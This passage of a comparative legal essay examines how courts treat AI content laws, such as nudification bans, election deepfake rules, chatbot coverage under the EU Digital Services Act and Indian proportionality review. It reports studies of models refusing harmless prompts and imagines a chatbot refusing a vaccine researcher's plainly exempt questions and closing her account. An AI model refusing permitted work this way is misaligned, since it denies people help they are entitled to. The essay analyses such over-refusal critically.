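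The state also argues more broadly that the ban regulates a feature of a tool and that only the tool's users have any speech interest. If a court accepted this, it might never reach the overbreadth question. But the feature is illegal because of what the resulting pictures show, so the ban looks content-based.

On July 31 and again in September, the federal district judge, Donovan Frank, refused to suspend the ban. In the second ruling he also found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which cites CBS Minnesota. The pause suggests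 the judges took xAI's case seriously, but it is unclear whether they were worried about vagueness, overbreadth or something else.

No court has yet ruled on the EU ban. Its preamble defends the ban as "closely tailored", prescribed by law and proportionate. A court would not accept that on the legislature's word alone, but the exceptions for consent and unrealistic images offer some support. Unlike the copyright rule in the Polish case, the ban doesn't require providers to keep lawful images available. A provider worried about a fine of 7% of turnover could refuse all nudity, including life drawing. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also complains that lawmakers rushed the ban through the wrong procedure. That could matter if a court asked how carefully they had considered the alternatives.

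### Do laws make models refuse too much?

Researchers have measured how often models refuse harmless requests, but most have not studied why. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them with Meta's standard instructions and 14% without those instructions, so the instructions clearly caused many of the refusals. The results don't show whether Meta wrote the instructions because of legal risk, bad publicity or real concern about harm. The models tested are also now old.

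For *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) tested popular chatbots on material closer to political speech. The chatbots refused about 40% of 140 prompts on controversial subjects. They attributed the refusals to the companies' broad and vague usage policies. The study did not compare refusals before and after a law took effect, so it cannot show that any law caused them.

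China offers clearer evidence that law can shape refusals. A 2024 Chinese technical standard calls for developers to test that their models refuse at least 95% of a bank of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the questions they are supposed to answer. The forbidden questions include political ones that a democratic government could not ban, but the 5% limit shows that a regulator can penalise excessive refusals as well as missed ones.

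Grok's response to the Minnesota ban is the most direct US evidence so far. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI had changed the product in Minnesota before the September ruling. The change occurred in one state around the time of that state's law, which suggests that the law caused it. It does not show that Grok began refusing lawful requests, because the legislature wanted fake nudes blocked. Testing for that would require sending the same lawful prompts, such as requests for swimwear or satire, from Minnesota and a neighbouring state, and repeating the test now that the ban is on hold.

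## Election deepfake laws compared

Few people defend the images that nudification bans cover, but more defend fake videos of politicians, because satire is an old part of election campaigns and courts protect political speech more strongly than almost anything else. Several governments have still banned these videos or required labels on them. American courts have now ruled on enough state laws that we can compare the results with those in countries that use proportionality review.

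### Lies and the First Amendment

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a California water board member who had never served in the military, told a public meeting that he was a retired Marine and had received the Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act made his claim about the medal a crime, and the government argued that the First Amendment does not protect false statements at all. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected that argument and struck down the law by six votes to three.

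Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, reasoned that laws against fraud, perjury and defamation punish lies because the lies cause further harm, such as lost money or a false conviction, while the Stolen Valor Act punished the lie alone. Kennedy also suggested that a public database of medal recipients would let anyone expose a liar. Justice Breyer, in a separate opinion, thought political lies are more likely to change what people do, such as how they vote, but that prosecuting them is especially dangerous because officials can choose whose lies to punish.

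Congress passed a narrower law in 2013, covering people who lie about military medals to get money or another tangible benefit. Similarly, a state that bans election deepfakes must identify a harm beyond the falsehood and explain why nothing milder than a ban would prevent it.

### California's two laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a fake campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He put "parody" in the title. Elon Musk reposted the video, which got more than 100 million views, and Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that it "should be illegal", according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), filed for some of the laws' challengers. Newsom signed two bills on September 17. Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law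 Institute.

The first law, AB 2839, applied to people who distribute election material. It banned realistic fake audio or video of a candidate that was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or chances, and similar fakes about election officials and voting equipment. Satire was legal only with a label. The government or anyone who received the material could sue.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that AB 2839, California's election deepfake law, violated the First Amendment. The law regulated speech based on its topic. It also discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. California compared AB 2839 to defamation and fraud laws, but Mendez answered that those require actual harm and normally let only the victim sue.

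Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections. He cited robocalls in early 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. But he thought California had ignored milder measures, such as banning only false statements about when and where to vote, letting only injured candidates sue, or relying on existing laws and fact-checking. California's expert testified that deepfakes spread too fast for the government to correct. The challengers' expert pointed to the chatbot Grok and to Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts. That evidence showed that people use these tools, but not that corrections reach voters before they vote. Under strict scrutiny, though, California had to prove that the alternatives would fail.

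The New Hampshire calls cast some doubt on Mendez's confidence in existing laws. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind them $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

Mendez also rejected the required satire label. It would often have filled the screen, and he wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He found the law too vague as well, since a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might repel some voters and attract others. California's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video. Mendez found the whole law invalid, but his order protects only the people who sued from its enforcement.

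The second law, AB 2655, applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. They had to give Californians a way to report election deepfakes, answer each report within 36 hours, and remove or label the covered material within 72 hours. The law exempted satire without defining it. Rumble, a video site that sued, receives about 12,000 hours of new video a day. It said it knew of no software that could identify deceptive content, so its employees would have had to research candidates in local races. Similar pressure on platforms led France's Constitutional Council to strike down the Avia law.

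Mendez did not rule on that argument. He ruled in August 2025 that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that California has asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse him. The challengers want the court to uphold the result under Section 230 or, failing that, the First Amendment. The appeal concerns only AB 2655, and the Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled.

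### Minnesota, Hawaii and Montana

In 2023, Minnesota made it a crime to knowingly distribute deepfakes within 90 days of an election to influence voters, according to AI for Lawyers' *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*. A 2024 amendment changed the window to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the period after absentee voting begins. Convicted candidates can lose their nomination or office.

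Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, sued over Minnesota's political deepfake ban in September 2024. The state's expert on AI deception filed a statement citing articles that ChatGPT had invented. The judge excluded the statement but still refused to suspend the law. The Eighth Circuit agreed in February 2026, reasoning that Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)).

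X sued separately, but in December 2025 the same judge denied it an early win because X had not shown that the law could harm it (Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*). X amended its complaint, and Minnesota replied in September 2026 that the company still faced no credible threat of prosecution (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*). No court has decided whether Minnesota's law violates the First Amendment.

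A guest on MPR News (2026) said that a ban on intimate images is probably easier to defend than a ban on political deepfakes. That is right doctrinally, but the challengers' delay has mattered more in Minnesota so far, so whether a law is in force is poor evidence of whether it is constitutional. The Eighth Circuit left the election law in force because Franson had waited. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, a district judge refused in September to suspend the nudification ban, mainly because xAI had waited. The Eighth Circuit paused that ban the following month while xAI appeals, according to Reuters.

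Hawaii's law barred people from recklessly distributing deceptive AI election advertisements without a disclaimer. A federal judge struck it down in January 2026 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). In March, Clay Calvert wrote in *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026) that the ruling was a victory for satire.

Montana required disclaimers on negative AI advertisements, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). A political committee had mailed voters AI-altered pictures of candidates holding pride flags, and the candidates complained. Montana's regulator eventually decided that the pictures were satire and needed no disclaimer (KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*). In September 2026 a federal judge ruled for the committee,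 finding that the law restricted speech based on its content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she protected only the committee and its treasurer because the Supreme Court had limited broader orders in *Trump v. CASA* (2025).

### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea's ban, added to its election law in December 2023, is much stricter. For the 90 days before a vote, nobody may make or share AI-generated campaign images, audio or video that are hard to tell from reality. The ban applies even if the material is labelled, and even to candidates using AI avatars of themselves. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. Before the 90 days begin, the same material is legal with a label.

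The National Election Commission acted on 388 cases in the 2024 parliamentary election, mostly by asking for posts to be deleted. It acted on more than 10,000 in the 2025 presidential election. The increase may reflect better AI tools, closer monitoring or both. The figures do not measure how many posts deceived anyone, because the ban covers honest material too.

South Korea's Constitutional Court uses the four-stage proportionality test but does not appear to have ruled on the deepfake ban. In 2011 it held that the authorities could not apply a 180-day ban on campaign material to internet posts, partly because posting online is cheap and open to everyone. A challenger's strongest argument against the deepfake ban would probably be at the necessity stage. The government already accepts labelled deepfakes until the 90-day ban begins, so it would have to explain why labels are not enough after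 that. It could argue that people crop labels out and that there is less time to correct a fake as the vote approaches. This is convincing for the last week of the ban but less so for the first.

In Brazil, the Superior Electoral Court writes campaign rules and judges breaches of them. Since February 2024 it has banned deepfake audio and video that help or harm a candidate, even if the person depicted consents, and required labels on other AI campaign material. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose the candidacy or the office. In March 2026 the court also banned new AI content showing candidates, with the ban running from 72 hours before a vote until 24 hours after it, and barred AI systems from recommending candidates, even when a user asks. An American court would almost certainly strike down the rule on recommendations, which requires AI systems to refuse political speech.

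In 2018, Brazil's Supreme Federal Court unanimously struck down a law that stopped broadcasters from ridiculing candidates during campaigns. But in 2023 it upheld the electoral court's power to order quick removal of election falsehoods. A Brazilian satirist could cite the 2018 ruling against the deepfake ban, although three of the electoral court's seven judges also sit on the Supreme Federal Court.

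### The European label

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes rather than banning them. Since August 2, 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a realistic fake of a person, place or event has had to disclose that it is artificial. People acting privately are exempt. For obviously satirical or artistic work, the disclosure must not spoil the audience's enjoyment, which addresses much of Mendez's complaint about the joke. Companies that supply AI generators must also mark the output in machine-readable form, and generators already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply.

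No court appears to have reviewed Article 50, but France offers a precedent on election falsehoods. A 2018 law lets judges order platforms to stop the spread of false claims in the three months before a national vote. The Constitutional Council upheld the law but interpreted it to cover only claims that are manifestly false and manifestly likely to distort the vote, never opinions, parody or exaggeration. The European Court of Human Rights has been wary of fast-track procedures for election speech. In *Brzeziński v. Poland* (2019), it ruled against Poland after courts there had used a 24-hour procedure to stop a local candidate's brochure.

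| Law | Ban or label | When it applies | Satire | Intent | Remedy | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Ban | From 120 days before a vote; up to 60 days after for some content | Legal with a label | Knowing or reckless | Court orders, damages | Courts |
| California AB 2655 | Removal or label by platforms | From 120 days before for removal, six months before for labels; up to 60 days after for some content | Exempt | Platform knows or is reckless | Court orders | Platforms, then courts |
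| Minnesota | Ban | 90 days before a party convention; after absentee voting begins | No express exception | Knowing or reckless, and meant to affect the election | Jail, fines, court orders | Prosecutors and courts |
| South Korea | Ban, with labels earlier | 90 days before a vote | No express exception | For campaigning | Deletion, fines, prison | Election commission, then courts |
| Brazil | Ban on deepfakes, label for other AI content | Campaigns, with a stricter rule around voting day | No express exception | To help or harm a candidate | Removal, loss of candidacy or office | Electoral courts |
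| EU Article 50 | Label | Always | Lighter label | None required | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | National regulators, then courts |

Proportionality review and US free speech doctrine differ most on laws that cover only harmful deepfakes. California's law did not cover flattering ones, and Mendez called that viewpoint discrimination. A judge applying proportionality would normally count the law's narrower reach in its favour. South Korea and Brazil avoid the viewpoint objection by banning both kinds, but this restricts more speech. The Korean ban would still fail in the United States because it singles out campaign speech.

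Article 50 would have a better chance in an American court than California's label, because it applies to deepfakes on every subject and does not single out satire. But it would still compel speech by people who are not selling anything, which is why Mendez applied strict scrutiny to California's label. In Europe, Article 50's lighter label for satire would probably be enough for it to pass the balancing stage.

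### How far the election cases apply to AI safety

The California and Montana judges both accepted that the state had a compelling interest, but ruled against it on tailoring. A state defending an AI safety law should expect the same dispute, and it can learn from AB 2839, part of which required people to predict how strangers would react to a video. A law against answers "likely to cause harm" would require the same kind of prediction, but an expert could apply a law against giving out working instructions for a listed weapon by examining the instructions. Section 230 is less relevant because it protected Rumble on the grounds that users made the videos, and a developer would struggle to argue that someone else wrote its chatbot's answers.

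Counter-speech, the American remedy for bad speech, can work against election deepfakes because a candidate can reply to a fake video and voters who believed it can change their minds before the election. A reply can't make a recipe for a pathogen less dangerous, since the danger comes from the recipe being correct. A state could therefore accept everything Mendez wrote about fact-checking and still defend a narrow law requiring AI models to refuse requests for such recipes.

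A state defending an election deepfake law can show a judge real examples, because political deepfakes are common, but it is hard to prove that one changed a result. The challengers in the AB 2655 appeal say California never showed that the banned content had deceived any voter. A state defending an AI safety law has to rely on tests and forecasts, though nobody would dispute the harm if a catastrophe occurred. Both kinds of law have to prevent harm in advance, because damages awarded afterwards cannot rerun an election or undo a pandemic.

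Politicians also gain more from misusing election laws than from misusing AI safety laws. Newsom belonged to Harris's party and had called for a ban on a video mocking her, and AB 2655 would have let candidates sue platforms to get critical videos removed. Breyer's worry in *Alvarez* about selective prosecution plainly applies to AB 2655. It applies much less to a law restricting nerve agent recipes, which help no party in an election. But if a safety law also covered "manipulation" or "misinformation", officials could use it against their critics, and a judge would have good reason to treat it like AB 2839.

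## Complaints against AI companies for refusing or removing content

An AI company can train its model to refuse lawful questions, or close the account of someone who keeps asking them, even if no law requires it to do so. In the United States, the user has no free speech claim against the company unless the government was responsible for the decision. European law gives users more protection, mainly a right to an explanation and a fair procedure, but lawmakers and judges developed it for social networks, and it may not fully cover chatbots.

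### The state action doctrine

In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that a private non-profit running public television channels did not have to respect the First Amendment, because it was not part of the government. New York State requires cable companies to set aside channels that the public can use free of charge, and New York City chose the non-profit, Manhattan Neighborhood Network, to run the ones in Manhattan. DeeDee Halleck and Jesus Papoleto Melendez made a film about the network's alleged neglect of East Harlem. The network broadcast the film and received complaints. After a further dispute, it suspended both of them from all its services, and they sued.

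Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained that a private body can count as a state actor if it performs a function that only governments have traditionally performed, acts jointly with the government, or takes a particular action because the government compels it. Very few functions, such as running elections, qualify as traditionally governmental, and supplying electricity does not. Neither heavy regulation nor the city's decision to appoint the network made it a state actor. An AI company therefore does not become a state actor merely by holding a government licence or complying with a long safety statute.

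A chatbot user has an even weaker case than Halleck, because Halleck wanted to show her own film on channels that the law reserved for the public, while the user wants the company's model to write something new. If a state ordered the company to answer, the company could claim editorial freedom under *Moody*.

Other areas of law offer only limited help. A subscriber can sue for breach of contract, but terms of service usually give the company wide discretion, so she is more likely to get a refund than the answer the AI refused to give. Civil rights laws forbid companies from turning customers away for some reasons, such as race.

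### When the government is behind the refusal

An official who cannot ban certain speech directly might pressure a company to suppress it. *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York. According to the NRA, a gun rights group, she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018 and discussed breaches of insurance law. She allegedly said she would be less interested in pursuing breaches unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to scale back that business.

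The Supreme Court had to assume that these allegations against Vullo were true, and it ruled unanimously that they described a First Amendment violation, even though some of the NRA's insurance was illegal. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but they may not do anything that a company could reasonably understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. An offer to overlook other offences can count as such a threat. Judges look at the official's power, what the official said and how the company reacted.

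The NRA brought its claim against Vullo, the official, rather than the insurers that gave in. But the Second Circuit ruled in 2025 that she was immune from damages because earlier cases had not clearly established that conduct like hers was unconstitutional. A victim who proves coercion may therefore receive no damages.

Users who want a court to stop officials from pressing platforms to remove content must show that the pressure affected them. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials and agencies for allegedly pressing platforms to suppress posts about Covid (National Review). The US Supreme Court (2024) rejected the case six to three because no plaintiff had shown enough of a personal stake to sue. It accepted that officials had played a role in some of the platforms' decisions, but found that the platforms also had their own reasons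 to moderate and often used their own judgment. A user has to show that a particular official pressed a particular platform to restrict that user's speech. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, someone seeking an injunction must also show that they face a substantial risk of future harm and that a court order would probably prevent it.

*Murthy* would be a serious obstacle for chatbot users. A refusal may result from training done months earlier, for reasons the company has never published. But users can show more easily than the *Murthy* plaintiffs that the harm will continue, because a model will probably refuse the same question again.

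Some challenges to government pressure succeed. FIRE's *Federal officials agree to end censorship of Facebook group and app* reports that the federal government agreed to stop suppressing a Facebook group and an app that people used to report the public activities of immigration officers. An official would invite a similar lawsuit by pressing a chatbot company to stop answering questions about immigration raids and hinting that it might otherwise lose a contract.

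### *Lüth* and the Facebook rulings

Germany's *Lüth* judgment is the main source of the European idea of horizontal effect. Erich Lüth, an official, had called for a boycott of Veit Harlan's film, and the film companies sued him under a private law rule against deliberately harming someone in a way that offends good morals. The Constitutional Court held that constitutional rights mainly protect people against the state but also express values that influence all law, so judges must keep free speech in mind when they interpret an open-ended rule of private law. This effect is indirect because Lüth won by defeating a private law claim, not by suing the film companies for violating the constitution.

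In July 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its highest civil court, applied this reasoning to Facebook. In 2018, Facebook had deleted two users' posts about migrants as hate speech and temporarily suspended their accounts. The court accepted that Facebook could ban some legal posts because the company also has rights, including the freedom to run its business. But Facebook needed an objective reason for each restriction and a fair procedure. It had to tell users about a deleted post, at least afterwards, and warn them before suspending an account. In both situations, it had to give reasons, let the user respond and reconsider its decision. Facebook's terms promised none of this, so the court found the relevant clauses invalid and ordered it to restore the posts.

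Germany goes further than the Convention requires. In *Appleby v. United Kingdom* (2003), the owner of a shopping centre stopped campaigners from collecting signatures there against a building plan. The Strasbourg court found no violation, because the campaigners could still campaign in the old town centre or from door to door. It said a state might have to step in if private owners left people with no effective way to express themselves. Bassini finds that national courts in Europe have no consistent approach to users' claims against online services.

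### Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act

EU lawmakers have since adopted part of this idea in Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act, which requires online intermediaries, including private companies, to be "diligent, objective and proportionate" when they enforce their terms, with due regard for users' fundamental rights. The article does not require a company to carry content it has a good reason to refuse.

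Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, won a case under other parts of the Act. In October 2023, X made his account harder to find after he shared an article criticising an EU proposal to combat child abuse material. X's automated system had apparently misclassified his post about the policy as one involving abuse. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken its contract with Mekić, who paid for a premium account, and had breached the Act by failing to give him proper reasons or an adequate way to contact the company. His compensation was less than two euros. In a parallel case under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the same court ordered X to explain the automated decision.

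### Does the Act cover chatbots?

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to enter the Act's strictest tier (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts partly by searching the web (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026).

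This leaves it unclear whether the Act covers ordinary conversation. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) writes that the Act should apply, for example, when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when the user discusses whom to vote for. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social networking and not its messaging. They think OpenAI may still have to assess the risks of the chat function as a "related system".

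Legal writers had disagreed about whether a chatbot is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February that the Commission should look at what the service does for users, even if it writes an answer instead of listing links. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* finds some merit in this argument, since the Act's definition does not prescribe a format for search results. But it questions whether a service that writes answers is acting as an intermediary, and notes that lawmakers drafted these categories in 2022, before generative AI mattered much.

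The classification affects what users can demand, because the Act gives different duties to different kinds of service:

| Duty | Who has it | Can a ChatGPT user rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce terms proportionately (Article 14(4)) | All intermediaries | For search; unclear for chat |
| Give reasons for restricting content or closing an account | Services that store users' content | Only if ChatGPT counts as one |
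| Run a complaints system and take part in outside dispute settlement | Online platforms, except small ones | Only if part of ChatGPT counts as a platform |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, including to fundamental rights | Very large platforms and search engines | Due by January 2027, but gives no individual a right to an answer |

Lorente and Gardhouse argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT stores users' content, because it keeps their inputs and the customised chatbots they build. That seems right for saved material, and the argument would help a user whose account OpenAI closes. It would help less with a refusal, because the model has not removed anything the user wrote. Article 14 has the same difficulty, since it concerns restrictions on information users provide, whereas a refusal withholds information they want to receive.

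Treating chatbots as platforms may also disadvantage users. Stan notes that platforms are not normally liable for content their users upload, so the label could help OpenAI argue that it is not responsible for what its model writes. For chatbots inside social networks, Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports the Commission's view that the Act can cover an AI model built into a service the Commission has already designated. Grok on X, which the Commission began investigating in January 2026, is one example.

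Even where the Act applies, enforcement may be slow. Ireland's media regulator will help the Commission supervise ChatGPT. Its German counterpart acted on only 1.3% of the complaints it received in its first year, PPC Land reports. Researchers may benefit more from the Act than individual complainants, because they can request data to study systemic risks. They could use this data to find out which lawful questions ChatGPT tends to refuse.

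### A biologist's refused questions

Suppose a country adopts the narrow refusal mandate discussed earlier, which covers instructions for weapons of mass destruction but exempts general science. A vaccine researcher asks a chatbot how antibodies recognise bird flu. The exemption plainly covers her question, but the chatbot refuses to answer and cites the safety law. After she asks several similar questions, all just as clearly exempt, the company's software closes her account.

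#### Her claim against the company

In the United States, the complainant would argue that the company is a state actor because the law compelled it to refuse. The company's best answer is *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that nursing homes were not state actors when they moved patients to cheaper care. The state adjusted the patients' benefits in response, but the homes and doctors had made their own medical judgments. A law that requires "reasonable steps" also leaves the company to judge which questions are dangerous. If the law listed forbidden questions instead, the decision to refuse would look more like the state's.

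She might lose even then. In *Sutton v. Providence St. Joseph Medical Center* (1999), a hospital refused to hire a man who, for religious reasons, would not give his Social Security number. The Ninth Circuit held that obeying a generally applicable law did not by itself make the hospital liable as a government actor. That rule is reasonable when a company obeys the law correctly, because the complaint is really about the law. It is less satisfying here, because the company has refused questions that the law exempts.

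In Europe, she could use the GDPR to ask for an explanation of the automated closure, if a court agreed that losing the account significantly affected her. That right does not depend on whether a chatbot is an intermediary. A German court might also extend the Facebook rulings to her contract and require the company to give her a warning, reasons and a chance to reply. Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act would add a duty of proportionality if it applied. The company could argue that it refuses detailed virology questions as a precaution, and she could reply that checking her university affiliation would be less restrictive. She would have a fair chance of getting the account back, but a court would be much less likely to order the company to have the model answer her questions.

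#### Her claim against the state

An American court would let her sue the official who enforces the mandate if she could show that the law caused the refusals. The company's message citing the law would help, and so would proof that the model had answered the same questions before the law took effect. The state would blame the company's caution, arguing that the law exempts her questions and that AI companies refused some biology questions long before any law required it. The court could then dismiss her case under *Murthy* without considering whether the mandate was narrowly tailored. That could leave her without a remedy, because she could not sue the company under the First Amendment.

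A European court could more easily hold the state responsible for that caution. The researcher could cite the ruling on France's Avia law, in which the judges counted it against the state that platforms would likely remove lawful posts. The state would need to point to safeguards, such as a working route for verified scientists.

She would still have to show that the refusals seriously affected her. As in the Strasbourg case about blocked music websites, the government could point to alternatives, such as other chatbots. That argument is weaker when the law covers every frontier model developer, because other chatbots may refuse her too.

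## India's proportionality review of online speech rules

An Indian user who believed a law had caused a chatbot's refusals could challenge the law directly in a High Court or the Supreme Court. The government would have to connect the law to a ground in Article 19(2) of the constitution, which lists the only permitted grounds for restricting speech, and show that the restriction is reasonable. Indian judges increasingly use the four-stage proportionality test to decide whether a restriction is reasonable. The list limits the government more when judges require a closer connection between the speech and the listed ground.

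### *Shreya Singhal* and section 66A

In 2012 police near Mumbai arrested two young women, one for writing a Facebook post complaining that the city had shut down after a politician's death and the other for liking it. The police relied partly on section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which set a penalty of up to three years in prison for "grossly offensive" or "menacing" messages, and for knowingly false ones sent to cause annoyance or inconvenience. Shreya Singhal, a student, challenged the section, and the Supreme Court struck it down in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015).

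The court distinguished discussion, advocacy and incitement, and held that the state may restrict speech only once it amounts to incitement. It took this idea largely from American opinions. But it noted that Indian law is stricter in one respect, because a compelling enough purpose can save an American statute, while an Indian one must also fall under one of the listed grounds for restricting speech.

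The court tested section 66A against four of the eight grounds, looking for a proximate relationship with each (McCully, 2015, *Case Law, India*). The public order argument failed because the section covered an annoying message to one person as well as a message that might start a riot. The defamation argument failed because a message can be grossly offensive without damaging anyone's reputation. The court also found the wording hopelessly vague, again citing American cases. It did not need to weigh the section's benefits against its harms.

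The court upheld two other parts of the Act, according to Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Free Speech Under the Indian Information Technology Act*. It upheld section 69A, which lets the government block websites, partly because officials must give written reasons and follow a set procedure. It also narrowed section 79, which protects platforms from liability for users' posts. A platform now risks losing that protection only if it ignores a court order or government notification about material that relates to an Article 19(2) ground.

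### The four-part test

The Supreme Court adopted the structured test a year later in *Modern Dental College v. State of Madhya Pradesh* (2016), a case in which private medical colleges wanted to choose their own students and set their own fees. Five judges took the four stages from the work of Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, and upheld the state's controls. The colleges relied on the right to carry on an occupation, which the state may restrict "in the interests of the general public", a broader ground than any in Article 19(2) for restricting speech.

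In *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), nine judges recognised a right to privacy, and several of them required any restriction to have a basis in law, a legitimate aim and a proportionate effect. A second *Puttaswamy* ruling, in 2018, concerned Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The majority said that a judge testing necessity should list the alternatives, ask how well each would work, and compare how much each restricts the right. But it then accepted that Aadhaar was necessary for welfare payments, remarking that the challengers had not suggested an alternative, which came close to making them prove that Aadhaar was unnecessary. The majority did strike down the compulsory linking of Aadhaar to bank accounts as disproportionate.

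### Internet shutdowns in Kashmir

*Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020) extended proportionality review to restrictions on online speech. In August 2019 the government cut off phones and the internet in Jammu and Kashmir as it prepared to end the region's special constitutional status. Bhasin, the editor of the *Kashmir Times*, said she could not publish her newspaper properly. The government justified the shutdown by citing the danger of terrorism, which easily fits the listed grounds for restricting speech.

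The court held that the constitution protects speech over the internet and set conditions for any shutdown:

- Officials must publish the order, with reasons, so that people can challenge it.
- The shutdown must be necessary and proportionate, and officials must consider milder measures.
- It must be temporary, since the court ruled out indefinite suspensions.
- A committee must review it every seven working days.

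Yet the court only told officials to review their own orders under the new conditions. It did not restore the connection or decide whether this shutdown was lawful. It also declined to decide whether internet access is itself a fundamental right. High-speed mobile internet returned across the region only in February 2021, about 18 months after the shutdown began. If the government blocked an AI model, a developer or user could cite *Anuradha Bhasin* to demand published reasons and regular review, but the case suggests that a court would be unlikely to order the model unblocked quickly.

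### The government's fact-check unit

In April 2023 the central government amended its Information Technology Rules (IT Rules) to deal with false claims about itself. The amendment required platforms to make reasonable efforts not to host information about the "business of the Central Government" that an official unit had identified as "fake, false or misleading", as Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023* explains. A platform that left such a post up could lose its immunity. Kunal Kamra, a comedian who mocks the government, the Editors Guild of India and others challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court.

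The two judges disagreed in January 2024. Justice G.S. Patel would have struck down the rule because it let the government decide what people could say about it. Justice Neela Gokhale would have upheld the rule because she read it as covering only deliberate falsehoods spread with malicious intent, not satire or criticism. A third judge, A.S. Chandurkar, had to break the tie. The government set up the unit on March 20, before he had ruled, and the Supreme Court halted it the next day, according to JURIST's *India Supreme Court halts government fact-checking unit amid free speech concerns* (2024).

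On September 20, 2024, Chandurkar agreed with Patel. Article 19(2) does not list falsity as a ground for restricting speech, and he rejected the argument that citizens have a right to receive only true information. He found the wording vague and the rule disproportionate, and saw no good reason to police a claim online when a newspaper could print it freely. The government appealed, and at a hearing in March 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend his ruling. According to The Wire's *Apex Court Urges Balance*, the government was asked who decides what is fake and answered "when we see it, we know it is fake", which rather supports the vagueness objection.

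Patel and Gokhale reviewed the same wording, with the same precedents and arguments before them. They differed mainly on how officials would use the word "misleading". The four-stage test cannot settle that disagreement, because a judge has to decide how much speech a rule restricts before comparing it with a milder one.

### X Corp. and the Sahyog portal

Sahyog is a government website through which officials send takedown notices to platforms. X Corp. argued that the site lets officials avoid the safeguards that persuaded the Supreme Court to uphold section 69A. The notices instead rely on section 79(3)(b), under which a platform that ignores a notice can lose its immunity. Few companies would take that risk for a stranger's post, though the government can reply that they remain free to keep the post up and defend it in court.

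On September 24, 2025, Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court dismissed the challenge. He wrote that social media "cannot be left in a state of anarchic freedom" (Verdictum, *No Social Media Platform Can Treat Indian Marketplace As A Mere Playground*). He also warned against relying too much on *Shreya Singhal* and held that American legal thought "cannot be transplanted into the soil of Indian constitutional law" (Bose, 2025, *US jurisprudence cannot be transplanted into Indian soil*).

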